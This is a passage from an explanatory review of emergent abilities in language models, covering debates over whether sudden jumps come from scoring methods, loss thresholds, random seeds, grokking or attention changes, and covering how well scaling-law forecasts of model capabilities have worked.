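In another test, Word in Context, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's scores stayed flat as the model grew, and were no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason, and proposed trying one that reads text in both directions. PaLM, a larger model that Google later built with the same general design as GPT-3, did better than chance at 540 billion parameters. The GPT-3 developers had suspected the wrong cause and clearly didn't foresee the jump, but this doesn't prove that nobody could have.

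The size at which an ability appears also varies between families of models. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, while two older models with 137 and 175 billion parameters did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training text or a better design.

Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection to their claim, which is that when a long answer counts only if every character is right, small improvements can build up without affecting the score. For six BIG-Bench tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they couldn't use this to predict the size at which the scores would rise. They added that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where a model picks one label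 and so can't be partly right.

### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) expresses the objection as a formula. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, as L(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative. The probability of getting a token right is then p = e^(−L(N)). If an answer has k tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right, the probability of a correct answer is about pᵏ. This treats the tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue, but it gives curves like the published ones.

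For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives the following results.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter, while the share of correct answers rises from about one in nine to nine in ten. With an accuracy of 0.50 per token, only one answer in 1,024 would be right. The model would then have a 91 per cent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, and a reader might think that it could not do the task.

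We can apply the same reasoning to published scores. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1, 8 and 80 per cent for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If every answer had three digits, and a model had the same, independent chance of getting each digit right, these scores would correspond to accuracies per digit of about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. The smallest model would then already have been better than random guessing at each digit.

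Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they marked each answer as right or wrong, performance on the longer answers jumped. They then scored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to change to correct them, and performance improved steadily with size. They also generated more test questions, which showed that the smallest models did better than chance even under right-or-wrong marking.

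Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, where testers use 39 preferred ways of scoring. Two of them, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the abilities that an earlier list had classed as emergent. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often testers use each type of scoring, because if they use these two for most tasks, most jumps would occur under them anyway. LaMDA, a family of models from Google, provides better evidence. It seemed to show emergent abilities on some multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which takes account of the probability the model gave each option.

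They also produced a jump deliberately. They trained small networks to reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, and that it probably created some of the famous ones. Schaeffer and colleagues say they aren't claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, and blamed the effect entirely on the choice of metric. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence.

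An all-or-nothing score can still be the right one to use. If a model copies a ten-digit account number with one wrong digit, the payment goes astray, so the model's usefulness for this task does rise steeply. But the rise is predictable if accuracy per token follows a smooth curve, because a forecaster can extend the curve and raise the result to the tenth power. This requires the model's probabilities, since the all-or-nothing scores may all be zero.

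### Thresholds in training loss

A small model that trains for a long time can become as good at predicting text as a large one that trains briefly, so the number of parameters may be the wrong quantity to plot. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against training loss instead. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them twelve tests.

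Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. One of these four was MMLU, which has four options per question, and the models scored around 25 per cent on it until they reached that loss.

To test whether all-or-nothing marking had caused the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored two of the tests using the probability the model gave to the correct option. The threshold was still there. They also used the Brier score, which improved before the threshold, but they argue that this improvement wasn't a gain in skill. The Brier score is a sum of squared errors, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25²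 = 0.75. A model that always gives the first option a probability of 1 scores 0 when that option is right and 2 when it is wrong, an average of 1.5 if the right answers are evenly spread. If the second model learns to spread its probability evenly, its Brier score halves, although it is no better at identifying the right answer.

A smooth score can therefore hide a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to test LaMDA, so part of the smooth improvement they found could hide one. Someone would have to compare LaMDA's Brier scores with those of an even guess to find out.

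Du and colleagues' result is strong evidence that some abilities start late, but weaker evidence that they arrive suddenly. In their graphs, performance starts to rise at the threshold and continues to rise gradually as the loss falls. The agreement between the four thresholds is less striking because one test is a Chinese translation of another and the remaining two are both multiple-choice examinations. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so we can't compare it directly with the loss of a model trained on something else.

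*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports the same pattern in very different data, where models had to resume an earlier sequence. Larger models learned to do this from fewer training examples, but models of nearly all sizes acquired each ability at about the same loss. In one comparison, the smallest model acquired the ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

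If an ability appears only below a certain loss, then for a fixed amount of training text it appears only above a certain model size. Suppose the loss is L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size can remove. An ability that requires a loss below η then requires more than N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. For example, with the invented values L∞ = 1.8, N₀ = 1 billion, α = 0.5 and η = 2.2, the model needs more than 0.4⁻² = 6.25 billion parameters. A developer who knew these four numbers could predict the size at which scores would start to rise, even though the scores of smaller models would all be flat. But Du and colleagues found η by watching models cross it, and nobody knows its value for an ability that no model has yet shown.

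### Training the same model many times

Researchers usually train one model of each size because training is expensive. But each training run starts from random parameter values and shuffles the training text, and a number called the seed determines both. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks hundreds of times with the same data and settings, changing only the seed.

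In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, those of networks that had learned to add longer numbers and those of networks that had not. As the networks grew, the proportion of successes rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

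An invented example shows how this can mislead someone who trains only one model of each size. Suppose models of four sizes have a 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent chance of success, and a successful model scores 90 while a failed one scores 0. The average scores are 18, 36, 54 and 72, which rise in a straight line. But a developer who trains one model of each size has a 54 per cent chance of seeing the scores jump once from 0 to 90 and stay there. Another developer might see 0, 90, 0, 90.

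Zhao and colleagues checked whether strict marking had produced the two clusters by replacing it with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. The clusters remained, so in these networks the skill really is either present or absent. They also found the smallest network that can succeed. When they added layers, the successful cluster first appeared at three layers, well below the depth at which most runs succeeded. A developer who trained one network of each size could easily overestimate the minimum.

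They found similar splits in ordinary language. They took two existing language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset their last layer to random values with 80 different seeds, and trained them further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10 per cent there were two clusters, one near zero and one at 25 per cent or above, and at more than 20 per cent all 80 copies did about as well as guessing or better. The clusters also appeared in the loss. A score near zero is worse than guessing, and it meant that the model was not answering in the multiple-choice format. The copies therefore differed mainly in whether they had learned the format, and only secondarily in what they knew.

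In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two different grammatical rules, and then tested them on sentences where the rules gave different results. Most networks with three layers scored around 70 per cent, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

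These results support the claim that skills can appear suddenly, since a single network either has the skill or lacks it. If the chance of success rises smoothly with size, a forecaster can reasonably estimate it for the next size up, but may still be unable to predict the result of one particular run. That is a problem for a developer who can afford only one run. Zhao and colleagues worked with small models, and nobody can easily train a very large one 80 times to see whether it behaves the same way.

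### Grokking and the measures that rise before it

A jump can also occur within a single training run. In *grokking*, a network learns the rule behind its training examples long after it has learned the examples themselves. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), Power and colleagues first described this in 2022, in a small network that was learning modular addition. This is clock arithmetic, in which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network soon correctly answered the sums in its training set but kept failing on all other sums for a long time. With more training on the same examples, it began to get the other sums right too.

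Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network does the sums. It treats each number as a rotation around a circle. On a clock, nine o'clock is a turn of 270 degrees and five hours is another 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. Nanda and colleagues could then measure how much of the rotation mechanism the network contained at each stage of training, and they found three phases. First, the network memorises its examples. Then this mechanism grows while performance on new sums is still poor. Finally, the network loses the memorised answers, and its performance on new sums improves sharply as the network switches to the completed mechanism.

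Researchers call a quantity of this kind a progress measure, because it changes steadily while the score stays flat. In this network, the mechanism grows gradually even though the test score jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, points out that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues had to know about the rotations before they could look for them, so someone training a second network on the same task could use their measure to anticipate the jump, but someone whose network is learning a task that nobody has analysed could not.

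Theories of grokking have made some successful predictions. The review describes a theory by Varma and colleagues in which a memorising mechanism competes with a generalising one. Training penalises large parameters, and the generalising mechanism can produce the same answers with smaller ones, so it eventually replaces the memorising one. Varma and colleagues predicted and then confirmed two further effects. A network that has learned the rule can lose it again if training continues on too few examples, and a network trained on an intermediate number of examples may learn the rule only partly. Liu and colleagues induced or eliminated grokking by controlling the size of the starting parameters.

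All this evidence is about delays during training, and it doesn't show that abilities appear in the same way as models get larger. Du and colleagues suggest a possible connection, which is that a language model may have learned some patterns in its training text, such as how to add numbers, while it is still poor at predicting the rest. They don't test this idea.

### A jump in attention

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for an internal cause in actual language models. They used Pythia, a set of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model saw a sequence of numbers followed by most of the same sequence again, and had to supply the next number. At each of the two largest sizes, all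 ten models learned to do this. Some of the smaller models never did, and the rest learned it at very different times.

In a typical run, the probability of the right number stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Baherwani and colleagues compared the attention heads in the two copies, which are the parts of the model that determine how much each token draws on each earlier token. Before the rise, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and another on the token to copy. The task requires both, which helps explain why performance rose abruptly.

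To test whether these patterns caused the rise, Baherwani and colleagues ran the earlier copy with the later attention patterns in 16 heads and changed nothing else. This recovered most of the improvement. In a separate experiment with artificial data, they pushed the attention towards the correct pattern from the start, and the network learned smoothly and almost at once.

The study measured a probability rather than counting right answers, so strict marking can't explain the jump. But the copies it compared were usually 1,000 training steps apart, and a change that looks instantaneous might be gradual between them. The study also doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change from the earlier copy, because the patterns it used came from the later one, just as the progress measures for grokking came from a finished network.

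### What would count as emergence

For Krakauer and colleagues, even a real jump in skill would not be enough to justify the word "emergence". They require, at a minimum, coarse-grained variables inside the network that explain or predict its behaviour, so that we can ignore the individual parameters. This is the requirement for a macro-model that predicts on its own, applied to the network's internal workings. They list five conditions, and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

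- Scaling: adding more parts produces a new internal organisation that has a short description.
- Criticality: a rapid change, like the freezing of water, produces such an organisation.
- Compression: the system itself uses a compressed description of its data.
- Novel bases: the system finds a small set of elements from which it can build up the rest.
- Generalisation: what the system learns from one task helps it to solve different ones.

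By this standard, a sudden jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. We can use properties of a liquid such as its pressure without tracking its molecules, whether or not anything abrupt happens. A program may do nothing useful until someone adds its last few lines, but its sudden success isn't an example of emergence.

Krakauer and colleagues also think that training makes emergence harder to establish. Training adjusts each parameter of a language model to fit an enormous body of text, whereas nobody designed silicon and oxygen atoms to make a quartz crystal produce a voltage under pressure. If the training text already contains most of what the model can do, its abilities are less surprising, and the model may need no coarse-grained description of its own.

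Krakauer and colleagues reject the comparison with phase transitions such as freezing, at least as it stands. *Emergence*, the 2025 review, calls the comparison more than a metaphor and credits Wei and colleagues with making it rigorous. But their definition refers only to what models of different sizes can do, and Krakauer and colleagues are right that a graph of test scores can't show whether a network has reorganised itself internally. They add that temperature is a single quantity, while the "scale" of a language model stands for billions of parameters or a vast collection of text.

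One candidate that Krakauer and colleagues consider is OthelloGPT, a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The model formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues find this suggestive, but they see only weak evidence that the model uses the representation to choose legal moves, and another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent abilities in language models is incomplete.

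Baherwani and colleagues have since supplied part of what was missing. They connect a jump in performance to a specific internal change, and their experiment shows that the change causes most of the improvement. But the attention patterns are not a macro-model, since someone who knows them still has to run the rest of the network to get its answer. The older work on grokking comes closer to one. Its rotation account lets us predict the network's answer without using its parameters, by turning two numbers into angles and adding them. This short internal description is enough for prediction, but it covers only a small network that does one kind of sum. Neither result establishes such a description for the large models that made emergent abilities famous.

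### Abilities from reinforcement learning

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and a program rewards good attempts. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) includes models trained this way among its cases of emergence and describes them as shifting from carrying out procedures to planning a strategy.

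The argument about scoring needs revision for models trained with rewards. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the trainer rewards only a fully correct answer. A model that gets each step right half the time earns a reward about once in 1,000 attempts, so it has very little to learn from. At 80 per cent per step it earns one about every nine attempts, and its learning could speed up considerably. The all-or-nothing score then affects how the model learns, so a researcher who later switches to a smoother score may still find a jump. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same model, one rewarded for complete answers and the other for each correct step, and comparing their accuracy per step throughout training.

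## How well new AI capabilities have been forecast

Since 2023, developers and researchers have published predictions of what larger language models would do and then compared them with the results. These comparisons are better evidence about predictability than the shape of a graph of performance against scale, because a forecaster may foresee a sudden rise and miss a gradual one. Forecasts of the loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text, have been accurate even over very large increases in computing power. Forecasts of test scores have been less consistently accurate, and their range is shortest for tasks that small models cannot do at all.

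### From computing power to a test score

Forecasters usually predict a loss first and then convert it into a score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did this for two models in the open OLMo 2 family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The loss they predicted was a "task loss", which measures how improbable a model finds the correct answers to a test's own questions. They assumed that it follows the same kind of curve as the loss on ordinary text:

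L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and E is the part of the loss that no increase in either can remove. A second curve, shaped like an S, converts the loss into a score:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

A model with a high loss scores b, about what it would get by guessing, and a model with a very low loss scores a + b. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k, which is negative, determines how steeply the score rises as loss falls.

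Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models to fit these formulas. They used four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained each on four different amounts of text. The ladder took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for the two large models. They also tested copies saved during training, which gave them about 1,400 points for the score curve.

They predicted the accuracy of both large models to within two percentage points on four of eight tests, including MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Across all eight tests, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. When they predicted accuracy directly from N and D, without first predicting the loss, the average error was more than 30 points.

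The errors for the larger model, as a percentage of the true value, show which of the two curves was at fault.

| Test | Error in predicted loss | Error in predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.9% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.4% | 17.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 18.5% | 4.7% |

For OpenBookQA, a science test, the predicted loss was almost right, so most of the error in predicted accuracy came from the score curve. For ARC-Challenge, another science test, the predicted loss was too high, which made the predicted accuracy too low. The largest error in loss, on CommonsenseQA, had little effect on predicted accuracy, presumably because the score curve is nearly flat in that region.

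Some of this success came from the choice of tests. Bhagia and colleagues left out two tests because their results were too noisy. They also gave the model each answer option in turn and counted the one with the lowest loss as its answer, rather than using the usual multiple-choice format, in which the model sees all the options and gives the letter of one. Models can't use that format until they have several billion parameters, so the models in the ladder would have shown no sign of the ability.

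When a small model's loss on a test fluctuated a lot across its last ten saved copies, the forecast for the large model tended to be poor. Forecasters can therefore use this fluctuation to tell which predictions to distrust before anyone trains the large model.

### How small errors grow

Two curves can give nearly the same values for small models but different values for large ones. In this invented example, C is computing power, measured as a multiple of what the smallest model used. Curve 1 is L = 1.7 + 2.3 × C^(−0.10), and curve 2 is L = 2.2 + 1.8 × C^(−0.14).

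| Computing power | Loss on curve 1 | Loss on curve 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.53 | 3.50 |
| 100 | 3.15 | 3.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.28 | 2.46 |

A forecaster with three small models could hardly choose between these curves. Suppose the score curve for a four-option multiple-choice test rises from 25 to 100 per cent, with k = −10 and L₀ = 2.35. The largest model would score about 75 per cent if curve 1 is right and 44 per cent if curve 2 is. All three small models would score 25 per cent, so the forecaster could not work out the score curve from them either.

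Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found this problem in real training runs. They fitted the loss curve several times, each time with a fresh sample of small models. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the loss that no increase in scale can remove varied widely. The further a curve is extrapolated, the more its prediction depends on that estimate.

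They also found that researchers can miss the loss curve if they choose poor training settings, such as how much to adjust the parameters at each step. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, no curve was visible. The curve was visible but imprecise with 64 combinations, and became accurate only with 256. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. For models with 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 per cent for models with 134 million. The test shows that good curves exist for models of up to 268 million parameters, the largest it included, but not that they extend to the largest models in use.

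Mistakes of this kind have led developers to train models inefficiently. Lourie and colleagues recount that the two most influential studies of scaling laws gave contradictory advice. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more computing power should increase a model's parameters much faster than its training text, and several early language models were therefore trained on too little text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices of method that matter most for small models.

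*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. It chooses correctly if the other three options have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has 0.5. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. Chance also adds error to forecasts. Zhao and colleagues found that two models that differ only in their random seed may differ in whether they can do a task.

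### The forecast for GPT-4

The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code that it had kept out of the training text. It fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and it was very accurate.

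OpenAI then forecast a skill. HumanEval is a set of programming problems that each ask for a short function in the language Python, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged these over a group of problems, and fitted

−(average log pass rate) = α × C^(−k).

Suppose a small model has an average log pass rate of −2, or a typical pass rate of 14 per cent. If k is 0.2, a model with 1,000 times the computing power has an average of −2/1,000^0.2, or about −0.5, which is a typical pass rate of 61 per cent. A smooth curve in the log pass rate can therefore predict a large rise in the pass rate.

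The smaller models in this forecast used at most one thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training finished. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

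This is strong evidence, because OpenAI committed to its forecast in advance and extrapolated a long way. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Small models solve such problems too rarely for anyone to estimate the pass rates, and the method requires every model to solve every problem at least once, given enough attempts. The forecast therefore covered improvement in a skill that small models already had, and excluded the problems where a new skill was most likely to appear.

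OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that did not continue. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One winning task, Hindsight Neglect, describes a bet and its outcome, then asks whether the person was right to take the bet. For example, a woman accepts a 90 per cent chance of losing 100 dollars and a 10 per cent chance of winning 10, and she wins. Her decision was bad, but a model that goes by the outcome will answer that she was right. Performance on this task had fallen as models grew, so anyone who extended the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but GPT-4 reversed it. A forecaster could not have worked out from the earlier decline where the reversal would come.

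### How many tests follow a predictable curve

We can't tell from one success and one failure which is more typical. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined other researchers' published results for 46 tasks. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent, were predictable by this test.

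The other 28 failed in different ways. On some tasks, scores fell as the loss improved, or rose and then fell. On others, scores were too noisy to use or showed no trend. On the rest, scores stayed low and then rose steeply, which is the pattern at issue in the debate about emergent abilities. Such a rise is hard to extrapolate from the flat part, but it can follow a regular S-shaped curve, so "unpredictable" here partly means that a straight line could not predict the scores.

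The result also depended on details that a forecaster might think unimportant. To compare models trained on different texts, researchers measure their loss on a third text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training text looked better than another when researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they used computer code. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell irregularly in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another. Both sets used some of the same training texts, but one gave the models fewer answers to choose from.

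The 39 per cent figure comes from one collection of tasks and models, and Lourie, Hu and Cho say that better techniques may improve on it. Bhagia and colleagues did better partly because they used a loss specific to each test and gave the small models the same design and training text as the large ones. The two findings are compatible. A careful forecaster can predict some scores to within a few points, but has to check for each test that a usable curve exists.

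### Abilities that small models do not yet show

If every existing model scores no better than a guess, there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information from such models. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task, and it lets a weaker model begin to do the task. With more examples, the improvement starts in models that are weaker still. Their method works backwards from this pattern:

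1. Fine-tune copies of small models, using a different number of examples, n, for each batch of copies.
2. For each n, find the loss E at which scores start to rise, by fitting score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B. This graph is flat at B until the loss L falls below E, then rises in a straight line.
3. Fit a curve for how this starting point depends on the number of examples: E(n) = k × (log n)^α + c.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that a user might include in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

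Snell and colleagues tested the method on four tests where they could check the answer: MMLU; CommonsenseQA; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. They used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They made each prediction from saved copies of the smallest model, almost all of which did no better than guessing, and used the two larger models only to check it. On all four tests, the loss at which they predicted improvement would start was within 0.1 of the true value. Strict marking can't explain all of these late starts, because MMLU and CommonsenseQA also show them on a continuous score.

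They then withheld the best of the small models to see how far ahead the method could reach.

| Test | Increase in computing power over which the forecast worked |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues acknowledge that these distances are short compared with the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's coding forecast. On GSM8K, one forecast also failed even though another that used weaker models succeeded. They attribute this to noise.

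They made one forecast for an ability that none of the models they tested had, which was solving the difficult programming problems in a set called APPS. Even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, succeeded only 0.16 per cent of the time. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to solve these problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range from 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this without a larger model trained on the same text.

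The APPS forecast also shows roughly how precise the method is. According to Snell and colleagues, going from 70 to 325 billion parameters would lower Llama 2's loss by about 0.15. If each doubling lowers the loss by roughly the same amount, a forecast that is off by 0.1 in loss, which they would count as a success, would be off by a factor of nearly three in the number of parameters. A developer who plans to make the next model three times larger would want a more precise forecast.

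They don't know why fine-tuning has this effect. It may bring out a skill the model already has, or it may speed up the learning of a new one. They also say fine-tuning may be less effective for agents, which may have to combine many skills, and they call for further tests of the method's limits.

### Learning from models that others have trained

Most researchers cannot afford to train a series of models of increasing size, but they can test models that others have published. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests. Computing power alone is a poor basis for comparing these models, because some developers get much more from it than others. But the models' scores on different tests rise and fall together. Three weighted combinations of the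 scores accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation between models, and the first, which resembles an overall average, accounted for nearly 80 per cent.

Ruan and colleagues used these three numbers instead of size. Within a model family, each number rises in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of computing power. A single S-shaped curve relates the three numbers to the score on a harder task across all the families.

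Researchers fitted curves to the scores of weaker models and used them to predict the scores of stronger ones. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and three-digit subtraction. For the non-arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more computing power than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and predicted the scores of the other 30. The scores followed smooth curves, and the predictions were much more accurate than those based on computing power. The researchers published their curves in May 2024 so that nobody could adjust them later. By September they had tested the curves on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions remained accurate.

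This is good evidence that some apparent jumps were steep parts of a smooth curve, which earlier researchers missed because they tested too few models. It is weaker evidence about abilities that are completely absent, since some of the less capable models already scored slightly above chance.

The method also needs the new model's scores on the standard tests, which are available only once the model exists. For example, Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from weaker models' results and GPT-4's own scores in subjects such as programming and general knowledge. A company that has just trained a model can use this method to estimate the result of an expensive test from cheap ones. To forecast a model before training it, the company would also have to predict the standard scores from computing power, which adds another error. The method's two trials on agents were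 also small, one involving two strong models and the other only GPT-4.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for early signs of an ability by measuring how well a model predicts each token of a solution written by an expert. A model that could never complete a proof may still assign a high probability to the crucial step when given the steps before it. Patel and colleagues define 80 such measures. One records how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely choices, and gives common tokens more weight.

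One study used copies of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, saved during the first 80,000 steps of a single training run to forecast its scores on ten tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further into training. For each test, the researchers chose the measure that best predicted the later part of those 80,000 steps from the first part, to reduce the risk of picking one that fitted by luck. The average error was about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on the ordinary loss and 5.5 for those based on computing power.

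The new measures gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA they missed by 6.9 points, while the forecast from computing power was almost exact. Their advantage was avoiding the largest errors, such as the 13-point misses that each of the other methods made. Patel and colleagues have not shown that the same curves hold from one model size to another. None of the ten tests required long chains of reasoning, although the team did successfully use the measures to rank 18 finished models on harder problems.

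### Overall trends and particular tests

People outside the laboratories usually see only published results, and forecast by extending the trend. An average over many tests should be easier to predict than any one of them, because some of the errors cancel out. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests in its Capabilities Index, and the best score on this index has risen by 14 to 16 points a year since 2024.

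Progress on a single test can be much less regular. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions. A forecaster could have predicted Epoch's index correctly for those six months without foreseeing this jump.

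Trends for a whole field can also fail to hold. The UK's AI Security Institute at first estimated that the ability of AI systems to carry out cyberattacks doubled every eight months, or almost tripled in a year. It later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year, and then found that new models had exceeded both trends. Experts have also underestimated progress. In surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected a score of 14 per cent in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, although on only one set of those problems.

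We can't treat these records as measurements of what larger models can do, because much else changed at the same time. Developers introduced new training methods, gave models tools and let them work for longer on each problem. The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, also affects scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 per cent on the same day with another, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working record.

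Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried to separate computing power from these other changes. They used results from thousands of open models, most of which other developers had fine-tuned or otherwise adapted after the original training. For each amount of computing power used in the original training, they estimated the score that only 2 per cent of models exceed. They made these estimates for one period of a few months at a time and checked whether they still held for models released in the next period.

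Four of the six tests covered general knowledge, science questions and some kinds of reasoning. On these, the line intended to have 98 per cent of models below it moved very little, and the share of new models below it was within two percentage points of that target. On difficult mathematics problems, more models than expected exceeded the line, and it kept rising. Developers were getting better mathematical results from the same amount of original training, so a forecast based only on computing power would have been too low.

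Even the four stable results are limited as forecasts, because Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models only over the range of computing power that both groups covered. They showed that the line stayed in place for several months, but not that it would hold for a much larger model.

A ladder of small models avoids this confusion because its builders keep the design and the training text fixed. This also limits its use for predicting the next commercial model, whose developer may change both. Lourie and colleagues point out that even the link between loss and ability holds only while the training data stay the same. A forecaster therefore has to choose between a controlled forecast, which covers only the effect of size, and a trend in published results, which reflects everything developers do but may stop holding when they do something new.

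Every method here forecasts a score on a task that someone had already defined. Snell and colleagues needed examples to fine-tune on, and Patel and colleagues needed experts' solutions. Ruan and colleagues needed weaker models' results on a task to predict how stronger models would do on it. Nobody could have seen the downward trend on Hindsight Neglect, either, until an entrant in the contest thought to ask models about lucky bets.

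## AI behaviour that no one had defined a test for

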